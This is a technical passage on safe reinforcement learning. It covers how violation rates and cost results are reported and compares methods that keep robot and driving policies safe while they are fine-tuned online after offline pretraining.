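If a policy completes 20 test episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is still 14%. A policy with that rate commits a violation in about one episode in seven, yet it has a 5% chance of completing 20 episodes without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 episodes without a violation, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one violation occurs, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 470 episodes instead of 299. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 1% from one of 2%, an experiment needs about 2,300 episodes of each policy.

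The policy keeps changing during fine-tuning, so there is no single failure rate p. The formula still limits the average failure rate over the run, because a run without failures is less likely when the rates vary than when they all equal the average. But it gives only a loose limit for any one policy. If each policy acts for three episodes before the next update, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, three episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

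Rare events can also make a measured average cost misleading. Suppose a driving policy has a cost of 18 in 99% of episodes and 300 in the other 1%. Its expected cost is 20.8, which exceeds a limit of 20. A test of 20 episodes has an 82% chance of including no high-cost episodes, and the measured average would then be 18.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding worst-case and tail measures in safety-critical tasks. One of these is conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. Estimating it takes many episodes, because the worst 5% of 20 episodes is a single episode.

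### Many episodes, few training runs

Test episodes are easy to run in simulation, so the main weakness of a violation figure measured there is usually that it comes from too few training runs. Researchers repeat training with different random seeds, which determine the initial network weights and the random choices made during training. All the test episodes from one run use the same policy, so adding more episodes measures that policy more precisely but doesn't show what another training run would produce.

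A confidence interval can be much wider when it accounts for differences between seeds than when it treats every episode as independent. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated driving policies with and without an extra reward from a model that compares camera images with written descriptions. They measured the catastrophe rate, the share of episodes whose cost is more than four times the limit. In the hardest traffic setting, with ten seeds and 50 test episodes per seed, the extra reward cut this rate from 31.6% to 19.4%. Treating all 500 episodes per method as independent would give a 95% interval of about 7 to 18 points for the reduction. Tetteh and Fleming resampled whole seeds instead and got an interval of 3 to 22 points.

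They also trained a second set of policies with the same effective configuration. Catastrophe rates in the two sets differed by 7 to 8 points in each of the three traffic settings. In the hardest setting, they differed by 11.5 points on the four seeds that both sets shared. Repeating the same method could therefore change the rate by almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement they were trying to measure. They conclude that the direction of the improvement is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

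Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs were typical in deep reinforcement learning. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of Atari games, then treated small samples of those runs as separate studies. The results varied so much that the published ranking of two of the algorithms may have been the wrong way round. They recommend bootstrap confidence intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs, but warn that these intervals are too narrow with only three runs.

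Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used *CRAX*, a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning, to measure how quickly uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on eight tasks. Averaged over reward and cost, the 95% interval for the final result was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. A narrow interval from three seeds doesn't prove that a method is stable. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

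Chen and colleagues average over five seeds, as do Cao and colleagues in their simulations. If five runs had a mean final cost of 18 with a standard deviation of 8, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 8 to 28, assuming normally distributed costs. With a cost limit of 20, a table that reported only the mean would make the method look safe, although its true average could be well over the limit.

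### Averages that conceal a bad run

Averaging across seeds can hide a dangerous final policy, as well as excess cost during training. Five runs with final costs of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 55 have a mean of 19, which is under a limit of 20. Yet anyone who fine-tuned one robot with this method would have perhaps a one-in-five chance of getting a policy whose cost is almost three times the limit.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that such uneven results are common for reward. They ran two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. About two thirds of the score distributions differed significantly from a normal distribution, and some had two separate peaks. In one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed, but their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. Confidence intervals hide these failures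 even more because they measure uncertainty about the mean, so they shrink as runs are added, even if the runs differ widely. Tanaka and Mahmood instead report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs.

Estimating percentiles also requires many runs. An evaluation with five seeds has a 17% chance of missing a failure that affects 30% of runs, and a 59% chance of missing one that affects 10%.

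Some statistics for summarising reward are unsuitable for safety. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of outliers. In the example above it would be 10, because it discards the run with a cost of 55. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this statistic but also gives the largest violation in any test episode and the lowest safety rate of any seed. It covers ten seeds with 1,000 test episodes each, so a single bad policy would be visible.

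### The timing and conditions of the test

Researchers usually test a policy at a few checkpoints during training, so they can miss a short peak in cost. Suppose a run of 500 updates has a checkpoint every 100 updates, and cost overshoots for 50 updates at an unpredictable time. The checkpoints have a 50% chance of missing the overshoot, which lasts 150 episodes if there are three live episodes per update.

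A summary that gives only the starting and final costs can hide a rise in between. In PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task, Cao and colleagues report in their main results that fine-tuning lowered the cost from 1.4 to 0.2. Their appendix shows that the cost first rose to 3.4 after 20,000 online steps and was still 2.7 after 50,000. In their other four tasks, the cost was below its starting value at every later checkpoint, but the first checkpoint was also at 20,000 steps, so a brief rise before then would not appear.

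The choice of measurement window can have the same effect. *SteinGate* (2026) reports the share of episodes that meet the limit during the final 20% of training, so violations in the first 8 million of its 10 million steps don't count. Tomilin and colleagues report the average excess cost over all of training, as a fraction of the limit. In a task where a simulated humanoid must keep to a speed limit, all four methods they measured this way met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier. For one of those three, the average excess was larger than the limit itself.

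Choosing the best checkpoint can also make a method look safer than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a 10% rate of unsafe episodes and a researcher tests each on ten episodes. About seven will show no unsafe episodes by luck, and reporting the result for one of them would suggest a violation rate of zero. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* also selects checkpoints on ten episodes, but avoids this bias by testing the selected policy again on the 1,000 episodes. Agarwal and colleagues found that, for reward, reporting the maximum score instead of the final one changed results by more than the actual difference between the algorithms.

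Many tests also switch off the random exploration that the policy used during training. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, use deterministic actions in all their main tests. Suppose a car drives 10 cm inside its lane boundary when it follows the policy's average action. If exploration shifts its position with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the car will be over the line on about 2.3% of steps, or about 7 steps in a 300-step episode. A test without exploration would show none of these violations. They are counted only if violations are recorded during the training episodes.

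### Missing denominators and missing harms

A failure count is hard to interpret without the number of episodes. Ten failures in 50 episodes is a failure rate of 20%, while ten in 5,000 is 0.2%, though the total damage may be the same. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the share of training episodes that exceeded the cost limit and the average excess among those episodes. Multiplying that share by the average excess and the total number of training episodes gives the total excess cost.

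The average excess per violation can mislead on its own. If one method has ten violations of 10 units each and another has one violation of 50 units, the second has the larger average but half the total excess. Averages over safe episodes can also mislead. *SteinGate* reports the average reward of episodes that met the limit, which could be high even if only one episode in ten met it.

A low cost may also mean the policy did very little. In the hardest traffic setting, 28.6% of episodes with Tetteh and Fleming's method had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for the standard method. On a simulated racetrack, none of their policies completed a single stage of the route, and costs were lower largely because the cars covered less distance. Part of the reduction in catastrophes may therefore be due to cars driving very little.

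The cost signal can omit harms. In the robot arm experiment, people judged whether the arm had touched an obstacle and recorded a cost of 1 if it had. A light brush and a hard blow counted equally, and a strained joint or an impact with the table would not have been recorded unless the arm also touched an obstacle. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting the severity of violations and the task success rate alongside the number of violations.

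### Violations in the tuning runs

Most published runs follow tuning runs, in which researchers choose hyperparameters, settings such as learning rates and controller gains. A table of final runs would leave out the violations that occur during tuning. If researchers compare 20 configurations with three seeds each, and every run has an excess cost of 2,000, tuning adds 120,000 units of excess cost before the reported run begins. On a physical robot, most of the damage would then occur during tuning.

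Tuning also affects which method looks best. Tomilin and colleagues found that three common methods kept their final cost close to the limit under most settings, but that their reward depended heavily on the settings. In a task where a robot pushes a block, changing one general learning setting raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake a competitor. A new method can therefore seem to balance reward and safety better only because its developers tuned it more carefully. The survey of contact-rich tasks recommends that researchers report how many seeds they used for tuning and what range of settings they searched.

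### A checklist for results tables

| Look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| The number of trials behind each failure rate | The precision of the rate is unknown |
| Several training runs, with intervals calculated across runs | The result may apply only to the policies in the test |
| The worst run and the worst episode | A safe average may include a dangerous policy |
| Costs from all live training episodes | Early peaks and exploration noise may not appear |
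| Fresh test episodes after choosing a checkpoint | The chosen policy may have been lucky |
| The number of live episodes in fine-tuning | Failure rates don't convert into numbers of failures |
| Reward or task success next to cost | The policy may be safe because it hardly acts |
| The events that the cost records, and their severity | Real damage may have a cost of zero |
| The number of tuning runs, and whether they used real hardware | The total harm may be much higher than the reported figure |

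## Can the learning method itself keep cost down?

Adaptive PID control needs a cost critic that distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones. Marvel, Chen and colleagues' method, therefore corrects both the reward and cost critics before fine-tuning, in a step called value pre-alignment. Other methods do not correct the critics but instead change which policy acts in the first online episodes, or which actions it may try.

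### Correcting the critics before the first live episode

Value pre-alignment uses only the recorded data, so it can't cause a violation. It freezes the pretrained policy, π₀, and continues training both critics on the recorded transitions without the offline penalties. SAC-lag then starts from π₀ and the corrected critics. During pre-alignment, the reward critic minimises

E[(Q_r(s, a) − (r + γ(Q_r(s′, a′) − α log π₀(a′|s′))))²]

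where a′ is an action that π₀ picks in the next state. The cost critic's loss has the same form, with the recorded cost c in place of r and a separate coefficient, α_c.

Apart from the logarithm, this is the ordinary training rule for a critic. It drops CPQ's term for raising the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions and its rule for replacing the next state's value with zero. In the earlier example, where an action earns 1 and leads to a state worth another 80, CPQ's target could be as low as 1. Pre-alignment restores it to 80.2. Running π₀ in the environment and measuring its returns would also correct the critics, but Chen and colleagues rejected this because it needs extra live interaction.

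The logarithm is an entropy term. It raises the estimates for states where π₀ spreads probability across many actions, relative to states where it strongly favors one. This encourages the fine-tuned policy to explore more where the pretrained policy had no strong preference. The term also applies to predicted cost, but with half the weight (0.0005 instead of 0.001), because cost estimates need to be more accurate.

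A theorem in the same paper bounds the error that remains after K rounds of re-estimation:

error ≤ √(Mε) / (1 − γ) + γ^K × (initial error)

Here ε measures how badly the network fits its targets in each round, and M is the largest ratio between how often π₀ visits a state-action pair and how often the recording contains it. With γ = 0.99, the part of the error from offline training halves every 69 rounds. The other part doesn't shrink with more rounds, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies it by 100. If π₀ visits even one pair that the recording lacks, M is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The correction is therefore least certain for out-of-distribution actions, the same actions that make fine-tuning dangerous.

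The rank correlations between predicted and actual returns follow this pattern.

| Critic and starting pairs | BallCircle, before → after | CarRun, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, from the dataset | −0.39 → 0.83 | −0.51 → 0.83 |
| Reward, random | −0.24 → 0.57 | −0.11 → −0.01 |
| Cost, from the dataset | 0.17 → 0.83 | −0.43 → 0.49 |
| Cost, random | −0.25 → 0.36 | −0.24 → 0.13 |

All eight correlations rose, and those for familiar pairs rose most. From random starts in CarRun, the corrected reward critic still ordered pairs no better than chance, and the cost critic did only slightly better. Chen and colleagues also found that the corrected estimates for unfamiliar actions tend to be too optimistic. They consider this useful early in fine-tuning because it encourages exploration, but acknowledge that it raises the risk of high costs.

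### Which parts of the correction matter?

Chen and colleagues removed parts of pre-alignment one at a time in BallCircle, where the pretrained policy had a reward of 166 and a cost of 11. All versions used adaptive PID control.

| Version | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pre-alignment | 603.9 | 19.8 |
| No entropy term | 511.3 | 16.9 |
| Reward critic only, no entropy term | 364.7 | 11.2 |
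| Cost critic only, no entropy term | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| New critics instead of the pretrained ones | 1.2 | 51.0 |

Correcting the cost critic as well as the reward critic raised the final cost from 11.2 to 16.9, still below the limit of 20. Inflated cost estimates had made the policy too cautious in this task. In CarRun, however, cost rose far above the limit when the cost critic was not corrected.

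The benefit of the entropy term is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues write that the policy's entropy is typically a negative single-digit number, so with a coefficient of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the term changes a predicted total by less than 1. Yet removing it lowered the final reward by 93. Moderate changes to the two coefficients made little difference. Some of that drop may therefore be due to variation between seeds.

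Critics trained from scratch on the same recorded data did worst, which suggests that the pretrained critics contained useful information despite their poor rankings. Chen and colleagues point out that pre-alignment lasts only a limited number of steps, so the critics trained from scratch may have had too little training. The experiment doesn't show whether they would catch up with more training.

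### Marvel against three adapted methods

No established method for fine-tuning safe policies was available for direct comparison, so Chen and colleagues adapted three methods designed for reward alone. SO2 improves the critics during fine-tuning instead of before it, by updating them more often and adding noise to the actions in their training targets. JSRL lets the pretrained policy act first, then hands control to a policy in training. PEX keeps both policies and uses the critics to choose between their proposed actions. All three used the same adaptive PID controller as Marvel. The table gives final reward / cost, with a cost limit of 20 and CPQ as the offline method.

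| Task | Marvel | SO2 | JSRL | PEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 603.9 / 19.8 | 58.4 / 2.0 | 1.6 / 165.4 | −4.3 / 39.9 |
| BallRun | 306.6 / 5.5 | 286.8 / 12.1 | 174.0 / 92.1 | −555.6 / 88.8 |
| CarCircle | 341.3 / 19.5 | 115.9 / 9.1 | 1.1 / 130.0 | −12.6 / 142.9 |
| CarRun | 547.5 / 18.2 | 522.2 / 16.2 | 126.6 / 128.2 | 153.0 / 38.8 |
| AntCircle | 5.6 / 0.9 | 3.7 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 1.9 | 6.9 / 2.3 |
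| HalfCheetah | 1,544.8 / 20.0 | 559.4 / 23.9 | 27.6 / 3.8 | −155.6 / 0.2 |

Marvel met the cost limit in all six tasks and earned the most reward of the four methods in five of them. SO2 met the limit in five tasks, and its reward came close to Marvel's in BallRun and CarRun. JSRL and PEX mostly failed both to meet the limit and to earn high reward. Marvel's advantage was smaller against some methods outside this group. In BallRun, SAC-lag trained from scratch finished with a reward of 315.2, slightly higher than Marvel's, at almost the same cost.

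A better offline method could also have earned much of the reward that Marvel gained online. Chen and colleagues tested a constrained decision transformer, a sequence model with about 600,000 parameters. Before any live training, it earned a reward of 521.7 in BallCircle (86% of Marvel's final reward) at a cost of 18.3, and 328.7 in CarCircle (96%) at a cost of 18.1. In the other four tasks, its cost exceeded the limit. After fine-tuning, it almost matched Marvel's reward in HalfCheetah, at a cost of 3.9 instead of 20.0.

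Marvel tends to keep cost near the limit rather than well below it. In four of the six tasks, its final cost was between 18 and 20. This fits the CMDP objective, since a policy that stays below the limit usually gives up reward. But if each unit of cost is a collision, the fine-tuned BallCircle policy collides almost twice as often as the pretrained one.

The final figures also leave out the early peak in cost that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In BallCircle and CarCircle, their policies came close to their best performance after 20 updates, or 60 live episodes. Their table misses any earlier peak because its first live results come after 300 episodes in four tasks and 2,400 in AntCircle and HalfCheetah, when cost was already below 20 in all six. If cost averaged 40 over the first 60 episodes, for example, the total excess over 20 would be 1,200.

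The table does show a violation in one run. Chen and colleagues also pretrained CarRun policies with BEAR-lag, and the pretrained policy had a cost of 17. After 300 live episodes, the cost was 60.0 with Marvel and 38.1 with the ordinary warm start. By the end, it had fallen to 19.2 with Marvel but risen to 50.1 with the warm start.

Another plot shows the highest reward so far against the total cost so far. At the same total cost, Marvel reached higher rewards than the methods it was compared with. This comparison comes closer to measuring harm during learning than final cost does, but it counts the highest reward even if the policy that earned it exceeded the cost limit.

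Marvel did not work in every task. In AntRun, where a four-legged robot runs along a track, fine-tuning improved neither reward nor cost much. Chen and colleagues suggest that pre-alignment didn't encourage enough exploration there.

### Predicting violations before they happen

Marvel relies on feedback from completed episodes to control cost. FOSP, which Cao and colleagues also tested on a robot arm, tries to predict violations earlier by learning a world model, a set of networks that compresses each camera image into a short description of the current state and predicts the next state, reward and cost that would follow a proposed action. FOSP uses this model to generate imagined sequences of 15 steps and trains its critics and policy on them. Because imagined collisions do no damage, the policy can learn from many more mistakes than it makes live.

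FOSP also estimates whether the policy can still avoid a violation. Let v(s) be the predicted chance of a violation at or after state s. The network learns it from the rule

v(s_t) = max(1 if s_t is a violation and 0 otherwise, γ_u v(s_{t+1}))

with γ_u = 0.99. A cost critic adds up future costs, but this rule takes a maximum, so ten later violations count no more than one. Consider again the car that is still in its lane but heading outwards too fast to stop. If it will cross the line five steps later, v is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95.

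This estimate then decides what the policy should care about in each state. During fine-tuning, the weight on an action is proportional to

(1 − v) A_r − v A_c

where A_r and A_c are the action's advantages, meaning how much more reward and cost it brings than the policy's average action. Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. Where v is 0.1, its weight is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, so training makes the action more likely. Where v is 0.95, the weight is 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85, and training makes it less likely. The same action is thus acceptable far from danger but not close to it. A single Lagrange multiplier for the whole task can't make this distinction by itself.

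### Choosing between the old policy and a new one

FOSP's objective still changes when fine-tuning begins, because the online version drops the requirement to stay close to the recorded behaviour. To soften the change, Cao and colleagues use policy expansion, the idea behind PEX. They freeze the pretrained policy and train a new one beside it. Both propose an action, and each action receives the score

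q = Q_r / R_max − Q_c / C_max

where R_max and C_max are the largest possible totals of discounted reward and cost. FOSP then picks the new policy with probability

exp(q_new / τ) / (exp(q_old / τ) + exp(q_new / τ))

where the temperature τ sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. If the old policy's action scores 0.45 and the new one's 0.40, a temperature of 0.1 gives the old policy a 62% chance of acting.

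The paper lists the temperature as 10. If the code divides by this number, as the formula does, the old policy's chance of acting in the example is 50.1%, and no difference in scores could raise it above about 55% in a task without negative rewards. The old policy would still limit early harm by acting about half the time, but the predicted costs would hardly affect which policy acts. If the code multiplies by 10 instead, the chance is again 62%.

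The score also gives rare violations little weight. Without discounting, an action that leads to five unsafe steps out of a possible 1,000 has its score reduced by only 0.005 for cost, and a gain of half a percentage point in predicted reward offsets that. The formula includes neither the cost limit nor the reachability estimate. The reachability estimate affects only how the new policy learns.

### Fine-tuning that lowered cost

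Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated robot uses camera images to reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. Pretraining lasted one million steps and fine-tuning 500,000. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning for FOSP and SafeDreamer, an earlier method that also combines a world model with a penalty on cost.

| Task | FOSP reward | FOSP cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost |
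|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 → 21.5 | 1.4 → 0.2 | 12.7 → 19.2 | 1.5 → 0.02 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 → 18.1 | 9.5 → 2.1 | 8.9 → 10.7 | 10.2 → 4.5 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 → 13.2 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 1.3 → 10.3 | 17.8 → 0.12 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 → 13.5 | 7.5 → 0.23 | 3.6 → 12.7 | 8.6 → 0.3 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 → 14.5 | 1.6 → 0.07 | 6.9 → 9.8 | 0.7 → 0.09 |

Cost fell and reward rose in every task with both methods, so fine-tuning a safe policy doesn't always end in violation. SafeDreamer's results also show that policy expansion isn't necessary for a low final cost. Its final costs were close to FOSP's in three tasks, lower in PointGoal1 and about twice as high in PointButton1. FOSP earned a higher reward in all five tasks.

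A world model on its own does not make the policy safe. DreamerV3, the world-model method that both FOSP and SafeDreamer extend, does not take cost into account, and its final costs in the same tasks ranged from 26.3 to 290.2.

These results look very different from the warm starts in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. FOSP aims for zero cost instead of allowing costs up to a limit of 20. It keeps the recorded data in its buffer during fine-tuning. Its offline stage also restrains value estimates without deliberately inflating costs as CPQ does, which leaves less to undo later. Several of its pretrained policies also had high costs when fine-tuning began, so there was room for a large drop. In PointPush1, most of the drop came in the first 20,000 steps, when cost fell from 18.1 to 1.2.

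Cao and colleagues tested FOSP in PointGoal2 with parts removed to see what each contributed. Without policy expansion, the transition from offline to online training was less stable. Other changes to the safety components made it harder to combine high reward with low cost. Cao and colleagues report these comparisons as learning curves, so it is hard to say how much excess cost each component prevented.

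The benefits carried over to a somewhat harder task but not to one that looked different. When a policy pretrained on PointGoal1 moved to PointGoal2, which has more hazards of more kinds, its cost rose slightly above its old level and then fell quickly. On a version of PointGoal1 with entirely different images, the same kind of policy failed to recognise the hazards and goals and struggled to complete the task.

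### Why safe recordings can produce a dangerous policy

FOSP's world model has to learn to recognize danger from the recorded data. The standard dataset for each simulated task contained 600 episodes, with 200 each from a safe policy, an unsafe policy and a random one. Cao and colleagues then varied this mix for the PointGoal2 task.

Policies pretrained only on safe episodes earned high rewards but often violated the constraints, while those pretrained only on unsafe episodes had low costs but also low rewards. Both results stem from the world model. If no recorded step has a cost, the model can fit the cost data perfectly by always predicting zero, and training on its simulated experience then gives the policy no reason to avoid hazards. If the data contain only unsafe episodes, the model predicts danger so often that the policy learns to avoid acting. Both tendencies persisted during fine-tuning.

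Adding random episodes to the safe ones reduced cost during offline training, probably because random behaviour sometimes runs into hazards. Deleting every crash from a dataset may therefore make training less safe. Policies trained on 900 episodes also did better than those trained on 600 or 300, though the improvement shrank as the dataset grew.

Someone has to collect the unsafe examples. For the simulated tasks, Cao and colleagues trained the safe and unsafe policies live for 1.5 million steps per task, three times as long as the fine-tuning run. Violations in a simulator do no harm, but on a physical robot, the violations behind such a dataset would count toward the total harm unless the recordings already existed for another reason. Cao and colleagues list the need for a large and balanced dataset as a drawback for safety-critical uses.

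### Letting the old policy act first

Marvel needs the recorded data to correct its critics, and FOSP keeps training on it. Sometimes the data are no longer available or are too large to keep using. Zhou and colleagues replace them with a short warm-up in which the frozen pretrained policy acts for 5,000 live steps before training updates any network. These steps fill the replay buffer with states and actions that the pretrained policy actually visits. The critic then starts training on more relevant data, which helps prevent the downward spiral in its predictions.

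After the warm-up, WSRL trains without any offline penalties. It uses ten critics and four updates per live step. In tests without recorded data, it learned faster than earlier methods. But these tasks had no costs, so the results show only that a warm-up can prevent a loss of reward.

The warm-up's cost is predictable because the policy doesn't change during it. In BallCircle, 5,000 steps would be 25 episodes. At the pretrained policy's cost of 11 per episode, they would add about 275 units of cost, and the policy would stay within its limit. In CarRun, where the pretrained policy had a cost of 72, 25 episodes would exceed the limit by about 1,300 in total. A warm-up is therefore safe only if the pretrained policy is, and it doesn't restrict the updates that follow.

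A warm-up could still help a cost critic. Chen and colleagues avoided live re-evaluation to save interaction, but a 25-episode warm-up would use less than 2% of a 1,500-episode BallCircle run. It would give the critic about 275 recent examples of unsafe steps from the policy it has to evaluate. Combining a warm-up with value pre-alignment seems promising, but neither experiment tested the combination.

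Some methods keep using the pretrained policy as a guide after the warm-up. In JSRL, the guide controls the first part of each episode, and a new policy, trained from scratch, controls the rest. As training proceeds, the new policy takes over more of the episode. The guide brings the new policy to useful states that it couldn't reach alone, but it protects only the steps it controls. If the guide drives a car safely for 150 steps and then hands over to an untrained policy, the last 50 steps can all be unsafe.

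JSRL's costs in the comparison with Marvel fit this explanation. In CarCircle, cost rose from 36.3 after a fifth of the updates to 130.0 at the end, and it also rose over that period in four of the other five tasks pretrained with CPQ. The handover is a plausible cause, though Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to uncorrected critics.

Guided Online Distillation (2024) applies the same idea to safe reinforcement learning. According to Chen and colleagues, its guide is a large decision transformer based on the language model GPT-2, and it was the only earlier work on taking safe policies from offline to online training. They left it out of their experiments because its model is much larger than the networks they tested, and used JSRL as a substitute. JSRL's failures are therefore only weak evidence that a guide with a much better pretrained policy would also fail.

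### Exploring only familiar actions

Another option is to limit the actions the new policy can take. *SPAARS* (Swaminathan and Hazra, 2026) trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the recorded actions. CPQ uses the same type of network to detect unfamiliar actions, but SPAARS uses it to generate actions. The policy picks a short code, z, and the network's frozen decoder turns z and the current state into an action. Because the decoder learned from recorded actions, its output should resemble them whichever code the policy picks.

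This restriction also limits reward, because the decoder can't reproduce every precise movement. SPAARS therefore removes it gradually. During the first phase, a second policy that outputs actions directly learns to imitate the decoded ones. The executed action then becomes

a = (1 − w) · decoded action + w · direct action

as w rises from 0 to 1. In an alternative version, the direct policy takes over only in states where the critics predict a clear advantage for it and roughly agree with one another.

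Swaminathan and Hazra describe exploration in the first phase as "safe by construction", but this depends on the demonstrations being safe. Offline safe RL datasets include unsafe behaviour by design, and a decoder trained on them would reproduce it. A familiar action can also be dangerous in an unfamiliar state. For example, hard braking may be common in the recorded data but cause a spin on ice. A mixture of two safe actions can also be unsafe. If one policy steers left round an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their actions goes straight into it.

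Swaminathan and Hazra prove that the mixed action stays close to the decoded one at the start of the transition. Their bound depends on how well the direct policy imitates the decoded actions, but imitation ends when the transition begins. The direct policy then trains on reward, so the bound no longer limits how far it can move, and by the end nothing keeps it close to the recorded behaviour.

The experiments measured only reward. On a simulated one-legged hopper, SPAARS started with a score of about 55, dipped during the transition and finished at 92.7, compared with 66.3 for a standard offline method. On a two-legged walker, it reached 102.9, compared with 78.3. Each result is an average over three seeds. The dip came just as the direct policy was gaining control, which is also when cost would be most likely to rise, but without cost measurements we can't tell whether it did.

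### What each method needs

| Method | Pretrained critics | Recorded data | World model | Unsafe examples | Cost measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvel | Reward and cost | Before fine-tuning | No | Yes, to train the cost critic | Yes |
| FOSP | Reward and cost | Before and during fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, mixed with safe ones | Yes |
| WSRL warm-up | Reward | Not during fine-tuning | No | No | No |
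| JSRL guide | Not essential | Not during fine-tuning | No | Not essential | Yes, in Chen and colleagues' version |
| SPAARS | Not essential | To train the decoder | No | No, they weaken its safety argument | No |

FOSP needs recorded data that includes violations so that its world model can predict them, while SPAARS needs demonstrations without violations so that its decoder can't reproduce them. A company with years of driving logs that include accidents could pretrain a cost critic or a world model. A laboratory with a hundred careful, collision-free demonstrations couldn't learn from them which actions are dangerous, but it could restrict early exploration to the movements they contain.

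An engineer who receives only a policy, without its critics or data, cannot use pre-alignment or FOSP's form of policy expansion as designed. The old policy can still collect a warm-up dataset or act as a guide, and a new cost critic can learn from those episodes. If the old policy is very safe, however, the episodes would contain few violations, so the new critic would start fine-tuning with little information about danger.

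## Does a separate guard prevent violations while the policy learns?

The learning policy still chooses most live actions under value pre-alignment, world models, warm-ups and the reachability estimate that Cao and colleagues use in FOSP. A guard is a separate component that checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out and replaces any action it predicts will be dangerous. The policy can then propose a dangerous action without causing harm, as long as the guard detects the danger in time and has a safer action available.

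### One action through the guard

*Failure-Aware RL* describes FARL, a guard for robot arms. Before fine-tuning, FARL uses recorded data to train a task policy and a recovery policy that moves the arm away from likely failures. It also trains a world model to predict failures.

During fine-tuning, the task policy proposes an action. The world model encodes the current state as a short description, z, and simulates the proposed action followed by the next H actions that the task policy would choose. At each simulated step, one part of the model, C_θ, estimates whether that step is a failure, on a scale from 0 to 1. FARL combines the estimates into

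risk = Σ γ_risk^(i−t) C_θ(z_i, a_i), summed from i = t to t + H

where t is the current step and γ_risk, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later steps. If the risk is at or below a threshold, ε_safe, the robot carries out the proposed action. If the risk is higher, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose an arm is about to kick a ball towards a goal on a small pitch, with invented settings of H = 3, γ_risk = 0.9 and ε_safe = 0.3. For a hard kick, the model's failure estimates over the four steps are 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4. The risk is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.729 × 0.4 = 0.50, which is above ε_safe, so the recovery policy takes over. A gentler kick with estimates of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 has a risk of 0.07 and goes ahead.

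The horizon H matters as much as the threshold. With H = 1, the hard kick would have a risk of 0.045 and would pass the check. By the time the ball nears the edge, the arm may be unable to reach it, so the model has to predict the whole roll before the kick. The physical robot acts about five times a second, so if a ball takes three seconds to leave the pitch, the model needs a horizon of about 15 steps. But each simulated step starts from the previous prediction, so errors can build up over a long horizon.

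### What FARL changed in Recovery RL

FARL adapts an algorithm that Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues presented in *Recovery RL* (2020). Recovery RL also pairs a task policy with a learned recovery policy, but it estimates risk with a safety critic, a network that predicts the risk of an action directly, without simulating the steps in between. The critic learns from the rule

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

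where c_t is 1 if the state breaks the safety rule and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − c_t) ends the sum at the first violation, so the result is a discounted probability that can't exceed 1. FARL's sum can exceed 1 if the model predicts that a ball will stay out of bounds for several steps.

Recovery RL's critic looks ahead over the whole episode, while FARL looks only a few steps ahead. Recovery RL's task policy learns mostly from live interaction, with a few demonstrations in the harder tasks, whereas FARL starts from a pretrained task policy.

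FARL freezes its world model and recovery policy during fine-tuning. *Failure-Aware RL* cites scarce failure data as the reason for not updating the recovery policy. Recovery RL instead keeps training its critic and recovery policy on live data. When Thananjeyan and colleagues switched off these updates in a block-lifting task, performance fell much less than when they skipped offline pretraining. Freezing the guard may therefore reduce performance only a little, at least in that task.

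The two methods also differ in what the task policy learns from a replaced action. If the task policy proposes driving forwards and the recovery policy turns left instead, Recovery RL records the proposal, driving forwards, with the result of turning left, so the task policy learns what its proposals lead to when the guard is present. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task. According to its formulas, FARL instead records the action the robot took. FARL updates the task policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online algorithm designed for data from the policy it is updating. A recovery action that the task policy would almost never choose doesn't fit that design.

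Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a da Vinci surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the robot. The ratio doesn't show the total number of violations, though, since 200 successes with 100 violations score about the same as 20 successes with 10.

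### Fewer failures, but still thousands

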